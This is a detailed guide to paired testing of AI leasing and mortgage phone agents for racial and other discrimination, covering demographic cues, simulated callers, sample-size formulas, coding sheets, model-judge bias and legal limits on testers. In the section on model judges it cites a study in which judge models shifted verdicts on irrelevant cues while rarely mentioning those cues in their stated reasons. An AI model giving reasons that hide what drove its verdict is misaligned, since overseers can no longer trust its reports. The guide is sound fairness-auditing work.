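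If the agent recommends homes, some profiles should include vague requests. Samad and colleagues gave each model four sets of preferences: two with concrete requirements such as budget and commute, and two that added subjective words such as "safety" and "community". They ran every combination of race, city, prompt and preference 20 times, because a single answer is weak evidence of how often a model recommends an area.

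### Step 3: Choose how to signal the characteristic

Every cue changes something besides the protected characteristic. The table lists the most common problems for mortgage and rental calls.

| Cue | What else it can change | How to limit the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Perceived education, income or citizenship | Use many names that people have already rated, and match them on class |
| Accent | The speaker's pitch, pace and personality | Use several speakers for each accent |
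| Dialect | The words themselves | Have speakers of the dialect write the lines, and check that the facts match |
| Plain statement of race | The agent's caution, since few callers announce their race | Use it as an extra test, not the main one |
| Housing voucher | Which homes the caller can afford | Judge each caller's offers against the homes that suit them |
| Child | The size of the household | Compare two adults and a child with three adults on the same total income |
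| Disability | The length and subject of the call | Have the other caller ask an unrelated question of similar length |
| ZIP code | Local incomes and house prices | Match ZIP codes on both |

Names are the easiest way to signal race, but they can also signal class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia, so a test that compares DaShawn with a white name common among graduates varies both race and apparent class. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides names with test data on how people perceive them. Lo drew names from published lists and rotated them at random, so that no single name could determine the result. Lo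 also planned not to interpret a difference between groups if results varied about as much between names within a group.

A name has no effect if the agent never receives it. On a phone call, the agent may get the name from the web form, or the speech recognizer may garble it when the caller introduces herself. The lender should check the name in each lead's record before counting the pair.

The control caller also needs a cue. GPT-4's recommendations for people of unstated race most resembled those for white people, so a caller with no name is not neutral. A shared script that mentions a church or a college might also reveal the same demographic information about both callers and weaken the contrast between them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine open models in which résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity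 after de-identification.

Different demographic cues can also give conflicting results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues including names, dialect, earlier conversation and plain statements. A single cue pointed in a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of the comparisons by race and 22.6% of those by gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but dialect did in six of nine comparisons by race.

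An agent could pass a test that varies only names and still serve some Black callers badly if the model responds differently to dialect. The lender should test at least two cues and report the results for each separately. Name and dialect are good choices for a phone agent because a name can affect the agent before the call and dialect can affect it during the call.

A voucher differs from the other cues because the agent has a legitimate reason to respond to it. When mentioning a voucher changed the recommendations, Lo counted the change as helpful adaptation if it moved them closer to the best listings available to that renter, and as worse service if it moved them further away.

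Some disability tests need no comparison. If a caller asks for an exception to a no-pets rule because of an assistance animal, the landlord only has to check that the agent recognized the request and passed it to a person.

### Step 4: Choose the caller

The lender can use a fixed script, recordings of real people, synthetic voices or a caller driven by a language model. The more freely a caller can respond, the harder it is to be sure that both callers in a pair behaved alike.

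| Caller | Control | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text script | Highest | Low | The agent asks something the script does not cover |
| Recorded people | High | Real accents, but no improvised replies | Speakers differ in more than accent |
| Synthetic voices | High | Depends on the quality of the voice | A clone may weaken the accent |
| Simulated caller | Low | Can hold a whole conversation | The two callers say different things |
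| Live human testers | Low | Highest | Slow and expensive, and testers differ |

A phone agent needs to be tested by voice as well as by text. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of customer service tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. Text tests also help locate a fault. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) gave models the same content as speech and as text labeled with the speaker's name, which separates the effect of the voice from the effect of the words. If the lender finds a gap by phone but not by text, it should check the speech recognizer first.

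#### Recorded and synthetic voices

A fixed script can cover most mortgage calls if it branches. The lender records or synthesizes an answer to each likely question and adds a few general replies, such as "Sorry, could you repeat that?" The test software picks the answer that matches the agent's question. It should do this without access to the caller's assigned race, so that it cannot favor one caller in the pair.

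Voice cloning lets the lender keep the words constant and change the speaker. *The Voice Behind the Words* used one male and one female reference speaker for each accent, so the study could not fully separate the effect of accent from the effects of the individual speaker or flaws in the synthesis. Ten or more speakers per group would be better. The researchers also checked that the recordings sounded equally natural and that a separate speech recognizer made about the same number of errors on each accent.

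The lender should copy the check on naturalness but be careful with the check on errors. Equal error rates helped the researchers test whether a model that understood everyone still gave some people worse answers. A lender testing its whole system wants to include mishearing, because dropping the voices that its speech recognizer often gets wrong would remove one of the main causes of unequal treatment from the test.

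A clone that flattens an accent has a similar effect. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), researchers played recorded voices and their commercial clones to listeners with the same accent, who rated how natural each sounded and how well the clone reproduced the original speech style. A lender can run the same check with a few dozen listeners. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a toolkit for testing voice agents, supplies callers with French, Indian, Spanish and Chinese accents and can add background noise. It changes only the caller and gives the agent no special settings, as a paired test should. A US lender would still need to add African American English and other local dialects.

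#### Simulated callers

Most published tests of voice agents now use a caller driven by a language model, which can answer unexpected questions and make thousands of calls. In *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simulated caller with a private goal phones a fictional bank's credit card agent, which can freeze or replace a card by changing a real database. A lender could use these methods to simulate calls, but none was designed for mortgage or rental leads.

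Simulated callers are easier for an agent to handle than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated customers bring the same 165 airline and retail problems to one agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for customers played by GPT-4o. The simulated customers were also more polite and gave more details in each message.

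A test with simulated callers may never reveal that a mortgage agent mishandles people who hesitate or get annoyed. Asking the model that plays the callers to act more realistically is not a reliable fix. In one study, giving a model a more human persona made some of its behavior more lifelike but lowered its overall similarity to real users from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated customers match real ones less closely for some groups than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to solve retail problems by typing to an agent. Among Americans, the agent succeeded for 50.6% of Standard American English speakers but only 39.4% of African American English speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with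 real customers by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American English speakers. The study used the same simulated customers for every group, so a company relying on them alone would have missed the gap between dialects. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

A simulated caller can also create a gap that the agent did not cause. If the lender tells the model playing the caller, "You are a Black woman buying your first home," the model may make her less confident, give her different priorities or have her ask about assistance programs. The agent then responds to a different conversation, and the lender wrongly attributes the difference to the agent. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists other common faults, including long-windedness and straying from the assigned role or the caller's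 goal.

The lender should therefore withhold the caller's race from the model that writes the caller's lines, and add the name and voice afterwards. It can then give the callers' half of the transcripts, without names, to reviewers who don't know each caller's group. If the reviewers can guess the groups, the callers probably behaved differently. But the callers might have been reacting to how the agent treated them, so the reviewers should start with the callers' opening lines, which come before the agent has said much.

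Standard quality checks may not catch these faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, ignoring a constraint or approving broken work. Four published sets of checks caught at most six of the ten, and one caught none. The researchers' own set, which caught all ten, checked whether the simulated users ranked agents as expected, whether they behaved like real users overall, and whether each one kept to its assigned goal, constraints and personality. The check on individual users matters most in a paired test, because the averages can look right even if one simulated caller forgot to mention her down payment.

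A lender can check whether its paired test works by planting a fault in a copy of its agent. For example, it could make the copy drop one in ten callers with Black-sounding names, then run the whole test procedure on it. If the test misses this gap, it would probably miss one of the same size in the real agent.

Simulated callers are better suited to comparing two versions of an agent, or to searching for unexpected problems, than to proving that an agent is fair. In research that *MirrorBench* cites, simulators with detailed user profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for math tutoring and writing documents. The lender should use branching scripts for its main test and have people repeat a smaller set of calls. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that this smaller set cover every type of task, with both easy and hard cases, and that researchers report whether it changes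 their conclusions.

### Step 5: Run the calls

The test should start where a real lead starts, usually with the web form, and continue until the follow-up ends. Each caller needs her own phone number and email address. The lender should keep both open for several weeks and record every call, text and message, along with her score and any changes to her record. If the agent turns her down, she should receive a denial notice, and the lender should record whether she does.

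Small details can invalidate a pair. The lead score described earlier penalized internet phone numbers, which are the cheapest kind to use in a test. Both callers should have the same type of number and an area code that fits the profile. The lender should also clear any record of earlier calls, or use a new number and email each time. Otherwise the agent may greet the second caller as a returning customer, or the database may merge the two leads because they share an address.

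The lender should mark test leads in a field that neither the agent nor the sales staff can see, because staff who know that a lead is a test may call back faster than usual. The lender needs the mark to exclude test leads from its sales figures and from the data it uses to train its lead score.

For each pair, the lender should choose at random which caller goes first. Both should call on the same day at about the same time, because an agent may transfer callers directly during office hours but only book callbacks at night. If the agent can take both calls at once, calling simultaneously prevents a rate change or a new listing from affecting only one of them. If the first caller books the last viewing slot, the second cannot have it. The easiest solution is to run each call on a fresh copy of the same database. In the live system, the lender can cancel each booking before the next call.

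**Software version.** The lender should not change the model, instructions, speech recognizer, scoring rules or listings during the test. Lo recorded the model's identifier, software version, time, and full request and response for every call. Vendors sometimes update their systems without notice, so the lender should get the vendor to agree to freeze the system or report changes. If something does change, the lender should analyze the results from before and after separately. The lender should also leave the model's randomness at its normal setting, as Lo did, because customers use the model at that setting.

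An identical-caller test runs the same caller profile twice, with the same name and voice, to measure how much the agent's treatment varies by chance. Some pairs of human testers already receive different treatment by chance, and an AI agent adds its own randomness.

If a caller has a 90% chance of a callback on each of two independent calls, one call succeeds and the other fails in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the chance is 50%, this happens in half of the pairs. The best agent that Bhosale and colleagues tested completed 49% of its tasks on average, so two identical calls to it could have different outcomes up to half of the time.

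These tests also reveal design mistakes. Two identical callers should do equally well on average, so if the second consistently does worse, the agent may be retaining information from the first call or the test may be using up appointments. The lender should run identical pairs throughout the test period, mixed in with the real pairs. If 20 of 100 identical pairs are discordant, the true discordance rate is probably between about 12% and 28%.

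Lo planned not to report a difference between groups as bias if it was smaller than the variation between repeated calls. This rule guards against false alarms but is too strict for a lender, because an agent can vary a great deal from call to call and still favor white callers by three points on average. That gap would matter to a lender with 100,000 leads. Tests with identical callers show how much random variation to expect, and a large enough sample can detect a small, steady gap despite it.

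### Step 6: Set the sample size

The number of pairs depends on the share that is discordant and the smallest net gap that the lender wants to detect. The usual formula, which R. J. Connor published in 1987, is:

n = [z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²)]² / d²

Here n is the number of pairs, p is the share of discordant pairs, and d is the net gap. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, z₂ is 0.8416. The online tool *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* applies the formula, and *mcnemar 2 sided* provides code for it.

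Suppose the lender expects 20% of pairs to be discordant, based on the identical-caller tests, and wants to detect a net gap of 6 points. With that gap, the white caller does better in 13% of pairs and the Black caller in 7%.

n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.8416 × √(0.20 − 0.0036)]² / 0.0036 ≈ 434

Among 434 pairs, the white caller would do better in about 56 and the Black caller in about 30. In the other 348, the two callers would do equally well.

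| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed for a 10-point gap | 6-point gap | 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 216 | 870 |
| 20% | 155 | 434 | 1,742 |
| 30% | 234 | 652 | 2,614 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A more consistent agent can be tested with fewer pairs, so a lender whose agent often gives identical callers different results may save money by fixing that before running the test.

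These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so the 434 pairs should use close to 434 different profiles. The lender also needs 434 pairs for each combination of group and city for which it wants a separate result. Testing three groups in four cities would take 5,208 pairs, or 10,416 calls. If the lender splits 434 pairs among three levels of qualification, it can detect a 6-point gap across all levels combined, but not within each level.

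Lo's 9,945 text calls to three models cost $57. Voice calls take longer. Those in *DuplexWorld* averaged about five and a half minutes, so 434 pairs of that length would take about 80 hours if run one at a time. The agent can take many calls at once, so the test could still finish in a few days. Repeating the whole test with human testers would be too expensive. Fifty pairs of human calls would reveal large differences from the automated results but could not confirm a 6-point gap.

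The lender should set the number of pairs in advance and test all of them. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look significant, it will find gaps that don't exist, and if it stops as soon as they look reassuring, it will miss real ones.

### Testing another company's agent

Fair housing groups, regulators and competitors can test an agent from outside. Spencer Fane notes that leasing chatbots have made this much easier, but outsiders cannot reset the agent's memory, freeze its software or read its database. They can still use new contact details for each caller, alternate the order of callers and run identical-caller tests. An enforcement group may need far fewer than 434 pairs, because it wants to know whether the company discriminated in particular conversations rather than how large the average gap is. It should also avoid filling a small landlord's calendar with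 viewings that nobody will attend.

**Recording.** Federal law lets a person record a call if one party to it consents, so the tester's own consent is enough. But California, Florida, Pennsylvania, Washington and several other states generally require everyone's consent to record a private call. When the two ends are in different states, it is safer to follow the stricter law. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a brokerage that recorded calls with Californians from its office in Georgia.

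It is unclear whether an AI agent can consent to recording on its company's behalf, and asking it may change how it behaves. A company's announcement that it records calls does not clearly permit the caller to record them too. In a state that requires everyone's consent, a tester can instead take notes during the call and complete a form immediately afterwards, as housing testers have long done. Text chat largely avoids the problem because the tester already has the words on screen.

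A website's terms may forbid false names or automated access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fictitious profiles on job websites to look for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the main federal computer crime law. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling, and a company could still block testers or sue them for breach of contract. A lender that tests a vendor's agent should get permission in its contract with the vendor.

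**Loan applications.** Under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a mortgage lender's or insured bank's decision on a loan or application. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison. The law also covers spoken statements. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), which concerned what a borrower said about his loan on the phone, the Supreme Court held that the law covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. That limit does not help a tester who invents an income.

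Mortgage testers avoid breaking this law by leaving before they apply, but AI agents make it harder to tell when an application begins, because one agent can answer questions, check eligibility and start an application in the same call. The tester's script should therefore specify when to end the call. If the agent asks for a Social Security number, permission to check credit or agreement to start an application, the tester should say she is only comparing lenders for now and hang up. She should also hang up if the agent begins to assess whether she qualifies, since Regulation B may treat a refusal at that point as a denied application.

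A more cautious tester can avoid false statements by asking a hypothetical question, such as "What could someone who earns $7,000 a month borrow?" The agent may then give a general answer and never score the tester as a lead, so the test covers less of the system. A lender testing its own agent has more freedom because it has authorized the invented details, but it should block credit checks and keep test applications from reaching other lenders, loan investors or government agencies. Outside testers should have a lawyer review the script before the first call.

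## Scoring the calls and reading the results

After a test, the lender has hundreds of recordings, transcripts and lead records. To compare them, it needs a coding sheet, a form with the same questions about every call. As in the early housing audits that Turner and James describe, each call should have its own sheet, and nobody should compare the sheets for a pair of calls until both are complete.

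### The coding sheet

| Item | What to record | What counts as worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing or loan officer | Whether the caller got one, and how soon | None, or a longer wait |
| Homes suggested | Number, addresses, and rents or prices | Fewer homes, or worse areas |
| Products and terms | Each loan product, rate, fee, deposit and discount the agent mentioned | Fewer choices, or higher costs |
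| Questions and documents | Each question, and each document the agent wanted before the next step | More demands |
| Facts in the lead's record | Income, debts and other answers, compared with the caller's profile | An error that hurts the caller |
| Call length | Minutes, and how often the agent asked the caller to repeat something | Decide in advance |
| Transfer | Whether a person took over, when and why | Decide in advance |
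| Follow-up | Every call, text and email in the following weeks | Less contact, or none |
| Discouraging words | The exact quotation and its time in the recording | Any |

Software can fill in most of the sheet from the lead database, the calendar and the callers' phone and email accounts. Where this works, it is the best method, because a caller's name or accent cannot affect a count of calendar entries.

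Checking the facts in the lead's record is this easy only in a test, where the lender has the caller's true details on a fact sheet. If Rosa, whose income the speech recognizer halved, had been a test caller, a program would have found the mismatch between the sheet and her record.

A longer call or a transfer is not clearly better or worse for the caller. A long call may mean patient advice or repeated questions, and a transfer may mean quick access to a loan officer or an extra step. The lender should decide beforehand how to count call length and transfers, or report them without concluding that either caller was treated better.

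Identifying discouraging words takes judgment, so the sheet should break the task into narrow yes-or-no questions. "Did the agent advise the caller not to apply?" and "Did the agent describe who lives in the area?" are much easier to answer consistently than "Was the agent encouraging?" The sheet should also ask whether the agent gave a specific next step, such as a date, a dollar figure or the name of an assistance program. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the answers that scored lowest for helpfulness were polite but about half as long as the best ones, and most lacked specific guidance.

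### Scoring steering

To score steering, the lender can look up the census tract of each home the agent suggested. The Census Bureau publishes race, income and poverty figures for each tract, an area of roughly 4,000 people. The lender averages each figure over the homes suggested to each caller, subtracts one caller's average from the other's in each pair, and averages the differences across all pairs.

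It should do this for more than one figure. Suppose a white caller and a Black caller ask a leasing agent for the same kind of apartment, and the agent suggests three homes to each.

| | White residents in each home's tract | Average | Poverty rate in each home's tract | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White caller | 60%, 50%, 40% | 50% | 7%, 10%, 10% | 9% |
| Black caller | 62%, 49%, 39% | 50% | 21%, 18%, 24% | 21% |

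The two sets of homes are in areas with the same racial makeup, but the Black caller's areas are much poorer. HUD's national studies would not have counted this pair as steering on their usual measure. On that measure, as Oh and Yinger define it (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016), steering occurs when the agent recommends or shows the minority tester homes in areas with a smaller share of white residents. Gross estimates ranged from 4% to 26%.

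Samad and colleagues combined seven census measures into an opportunity index. They converted each measure into standard deviations above or below the average, then added income, rent and homeownership and subtracted poverty, unemployment, public assistance and single motherhood. An index is a quick summary, but this one counts high rent as an advantage, which it may not be for a renter on a budget. A landlord that uses an index should also report the separate measures.

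The same study shows two weaknesses of its main metric, the correlation between a model's recommendations and the race of each ZIP code's residents. In some cities, Gemini recommended so few different ZIP codes to white buyers that the researchers could not calculate a correlation. In Houston, when models had to infer the buyer's priorities, none steered Black buyers toward areas with more Black residents, but the models did steer Black and Hispanic buyers toward mostly white areas. A test for same-race steering alone would miss this. ZIP codes can also contain very different neighborhoods, so census tracts are the better unit when the agent suggests particular homes.

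A landlord with a fixed list of vacancies can also score whether the agent passed over better apartments. Lo checked whether each recommended apartment had an alternative on the same list with lower rent, a shorter commute and at least as many bedrooms. Between 18% and 51% of recommendations did, depending on how many listings the model saw and how many suited the renter. The extra rent varied less, with the model's choices costing $518 to $564 more a month than the five suitable apartments that ranked highest on the renter's stated priorities. A landlord comparing tests over time should therefore measure the extra rent in dollars.

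When an agent serves a single building, location means the floor, the wing and the distance from the playground, because HUD's definition of steering covers those too.

### Who scores the calls

Human coders should score the items that need judgment, without knowing either caller's group or which calls form a pair. Replacing names in a transcript is easy, but the caller's dialect can still reveal the caller's group. The lender can solve this by giving coders only the agent's side of the transcript. If a scoring question depends on what the caller said, the lender can insert the plain wording from the caller's script.

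At least two coders should score the same sample of calls so that the lender can measure their agreement. The raw percentage of calls they agree on is misleading for rare events. Suppose two coders read the same 200 calls and mark whether the agent discouraged the caller. Both answer yes for eight calls and no for 176, and each answers yes alone for another eight. They agree on 92% of all the calls, but on only eight of the 24 that at least one of them marked yes.

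The coders agree on 92% of calls. But each answered yes only 8% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 85.3% of calls (0.08² + 0.92²). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.920 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

Researchers often look for an agreement score of at least 0.6 between coders. If a question scores lower, the lender should rewrite it or train the coders again. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two coders.

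People score calls slowly, so many companies use a language model as a judge to read each transcript and answer the questions on the sheet. The lender can measure the judge's agreement with people in the same way, but it should do so separately for each group of callers. Suppose an agent discourages 10% of both white and Black callers. If the judge catches 90% of the discouraging remarks made to white callers but only 60% of those made to Black callers, the measured rates will be 9% and 6%, and the agent will appear to treat Black callers better.

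### Bias in model judges

The judges are also language models, and they can share the biases of the agent they score. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models to label short texts. Some texts had two versions with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also 15 points more likely to label it angry.

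Names had much smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more employable, by an average of 3 points, but 18 rated them as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that outsiders check most often. A lender that tests its judge only by swapping names could therefore miss the larger effect of dialect. The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages, though nearly every model showed an effect in the same direction.

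Dialect also affects reward models, which score possible answers when developers train other models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models' scores matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English.

Whether a judge should be given two calls together depends on what information it has about the callers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, three older models rated tweets in two dialects. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together instead of separately, the gap between its ratings grew by an average of 52%. Comparison helped in *The Voice Behind the Words*, where the judge was given the agent's answers but no information about the speaker's accent. Scoring answers one at a time revealed no significant effect of accent,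 but in paired comparisons, answers to speakers with Eastern European accents lost 192 times and won 142.

The lender should therefore have the judge compare the agent's replies side by side only when the callers' words are hidden, and otherwise score each call alone. The lender should also run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count contradictory verdicts as ties, as those researchers did. Their judge still understated the problem. It agreed with people on the worst of several answers 61% of the time, and only the human ratings showed statistically significant differences between accents.

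Irrelevant details can change a judge's verdict even when the conversation is the same. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess human call center workers from 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details such as the worker's name, style or job history and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict flipped. The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across models. Telling the judge about the worker's past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates up to 16.4%. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly. Because information about past performance can sway a judge, a lender should hide the lead's score and the final outcome from its own.

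The judge's written reasons are a poor check on its verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues, such as a label describing a writer as educated, but most models rarely mentioned the cue in their reasons. Gender labels had no consistent effect. The shifts were larger where the criteria were more open-ended, which is another reason to use narrow questions.

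Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* that six models that judge speech consistently preferred louder audio. A lender that uses such a model to score recordings instead of transcripts should equalize the volume first, because callers' phones and voices differ.

Before relying on a judge, the lender should test it the same way it tests the agent. The lender can take 200 of the agent's conversations, change only the caller's name or dialect, and count how many of the judge's verdicts change. It should also have the judge score the unchanged conversations twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

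A sensible division of labor is to use software to count the facts, use the model judge to answer the narrow questions for every call, and have people read every call the judge flags plus a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, reviewers would not see the problems the judge missed. If they find no discouraging remarks in 200 randomly chosen unflagged calls, the true rate among unflagged calls could still be as high as about 1.5%.

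### A worked result

Suppose the lender runs 500 pairs, each with a white caller and a Black caller who have the same finances. An appointment means a loan officer phoned the lead within one working day.

| | Black caller got an appointment | Black caller did not |
|---|---|---|
| **White caller got an appointment** | 360 | 65 |
| **White caller did not** | 35 | 40 |

White callers got appointments in 425 of 500 calls (85%), and Black callers in 395 (79%). Of the 500 pairs, 65 favored the white caller, so the gross measure is 13%. Subtracting the 35 pairs (7%) that favored the Black caller gives a net measure of 6 percentage points.

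McNemar's test uses only the 100 discordant pairs, because the other 400 contain no information about which caller the agent favored. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 50 would favor each caller. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

(65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 900 / 100 = 9.0

A value this large would occur by chance about three times in 1,000, so p is about 0.003. The 95% interval for the net gap is:

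0.06 ± 1.96 × √(100 − 30²/500) / 500 = 0.06 ± 0.039

The true gap is therefore probably between 2 and 10 points. If real callers resemble the test callers, that means 2,000 to 10,000 lost appointments for a lender with 100,000 Black leads a year.

McNemar's test works only for yes-or-no outcomes. For counts, such as the number of homes suggested, the lender can use a permutation test, as Lo did. A program randomly swaps the two callers' labels within each pair, recalculates the average gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap.

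The lender also runs 500 pairs in which the same caller phones twice. The two calls have different outcomes in 70 pairs (14%), so the agent is inconsistent even with the same caller. Chance alone should therefore produce about 35 pairs that favor each side.

The 35 pairs that favored the Black caller are about what chance would produce, so they are not evidence that the agent sometimes prefers Black callers. The 65 pairs that favored the white caller exceed chance by about 30, which matches the net gap. The gross measure of 13% overstates the problem because roughly half of it is noise.

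The comparison is even more useful when the net gap is zero, because McNemar's test can't detect effects that cancel out. Suppose the 100 discordant pairs had split evenly, with 50 favoring each caller. McNemar's statistic would be 0, but 100 discordant pairs are still significantly more than the 70 among identical callers (p is about 0.01). The extra 30 would suggest that the agent favored white callers in some situations and Black callers in others. Grok 2 similarly favored Hispanic buyers in some circumstances and disfavored them in others.

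### Callers near the limit

An average can hide a problem that affects only some callers. Suppose half of the 500 pairs had strong finances and half were borderline, with debt payments just under the lender's 45% limit.

| | Pairs | Both | Neither | Only white caller | Only Black caller | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 250 | 222 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 0.8 points |
| Borderline | 250 | 138 | 36 | 52 | 24 | 11.2 points |
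| All | 500 | 360 | 40 | 65 | 35 | 6 points |

Nearly the whole gap comes from borderline callers. A test that used only well-qualified callers, as HUD's national studies did, would have found almost no gap.

The lender should test the difference between the borderline gap and the strong gap. The borderline gap is significant and the strong one is not, but two similar gaps can fall on either side of the threshold. Here the difference is 10.4 points with a standard error of about 3.9, which gives a z of 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.008.

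The pattern has at least two possible explanations. The language model may treat white callers more leniently in close cases, or the speech recognizer may get Black callers' figures wrong more often. Small recognition errors would change the result only for people near the limit. They wouldn't disqualify a caller whose debts take up 34% of her income, but they could disqualify one at 44%. The lender can distinguish between these explanations by checking the facts in the lead records for the 52 pairs.

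### Many comparisons at once

The coding sheet produces many outcomes, and the lender may split each by group and city. If ten independent outcomes have no real gap, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). All outcomes except the main one, which the lender chose in advance, therefore need a correction for multiple testing.

Lo used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. The lender sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. It then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and accepts that result and every smaller one. With ten outcomes, the first six might look like this:

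| Rank | Outcome | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents demanded | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | Days until follow-up | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | Loan products mentioned | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | Requests to repeat | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | Call length | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | Transfers | 0.120 | 0.030 | No |

Five outcomes have p-values below 0.05, but only three remain significant after the correction. A lender should still look into the other two. If the agent asks Black callers to repeat themselves more often than other callers, someone should listen to the recordings, because this check takes little effort and the pattern could reflect a speech recognition problem.

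### When a test finds no difference

A finding of "no significant difference" often means only that the test was too small. If the lender had run 100 pairs and found the same percentages, 13 pairs would have favored the white caller and 7 the Black caller. McNemar's test would give a statistic of 1.8 and a p-value of 0.18, so the result would look reassuring even though the agent was just as biased.

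The same caution applies to Lo's finding that identity had almost no effect on apartment recommendations. Lo estimates that the test would probably have detected a gap of more than about $350 a month in the rents of the recommended apartments, but not a gap of $50 a month, which would cost a renter $600 a year.

To show that two groups get nearly equal treatment, the lender needs an equivalence test. The lender decides in advance on a margin, the largest gap it would regard as negligible, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. The interval is 90% because the method runs two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap larger than the margin in each direction. Lo used this method to test whether clearer instructions would make the model choose cheaper apartments. With a margin of $50 a month, the interval ran from −$11 to +$18, so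 Lo could conclude that the instructions made no material difference.

Suppose the lender repairs its agent and tests it again with a margin of 3 points.

| New test | Only white caller | Only Black caller | Net gap | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | 38 | 34 | 0.8 points | 0.64 | −2.0 to 3.6 | Not shown |
| 2,000 pairs | 152 | 136 | 0.8 points | 0.35 | −0.6 to 2.2 | Yes |

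Neither test shows a significant difference, but only the larger one supports the conclusion that the groups get nearly equal treatment. That conclusion applies only to the callers, cities and software version tested.

The 3-point margin reflects how precise the test is. The law does not permit treating people differently because of race, even when the difference falls within that margin. A lender that knows why its agent favors white callers by one point should fix the cause.

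### What a result means in law

Some violations can be shown without statistics. If the agent tells a mother that a building prefers adults, that one sentence can violate the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory statements, even if the other 999 calls had no violations. People should therefore read the quotations from both calls in each pair.

Falsely saying that a home is unavailable is also a violation by itself if the agent does so because of a protected characteristic. One pair of calls can be strong evidence of this, but the landlord should first check the calendar for a booking made between them.

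A 6-point gap is good evidence that the callers' race affected the agent, because the callers had the same finances and differed only in the cue, but it is weaker evidence about any one caller. Of the 65 Black callers who missed an appointment that their white partners got, about 35 would probably have missed it by chance. The probability that race made the difference for a particular caller is therefore about 30 in 65, or 46%. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that her claim is more likely than not, so this figure alone would fall just short.

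She could add other evidence, such as a remark in the transcript, or a tester could repeat her call. If the white profile got an appointment in 38 of 40 repeats and the Black profile in only 24, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The government has an easier task when it alleges a pattern of discrimination, because it does not have to start with one person's call.

The cause of the gap affects which laws apply. No court appears to have decided how these categories apply to a language model, so what follows is interpretation.

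| Test result | Likely legal category | Main difficulty for a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Gap appears when only the name changes | Disparate treatment | The lender will say that nobody intended it |
| Gap appears with an accent but disappears in text | Disparate impact, mainly under the Fair Housing Act and state law | Identifying the policy and showing its effect on real leads |
| Gap appears only in who gets a callback | Either of the above | ECOA may not cover a lead who has not applied |
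| No significant gap in a small test | None | The result proves little for either side |

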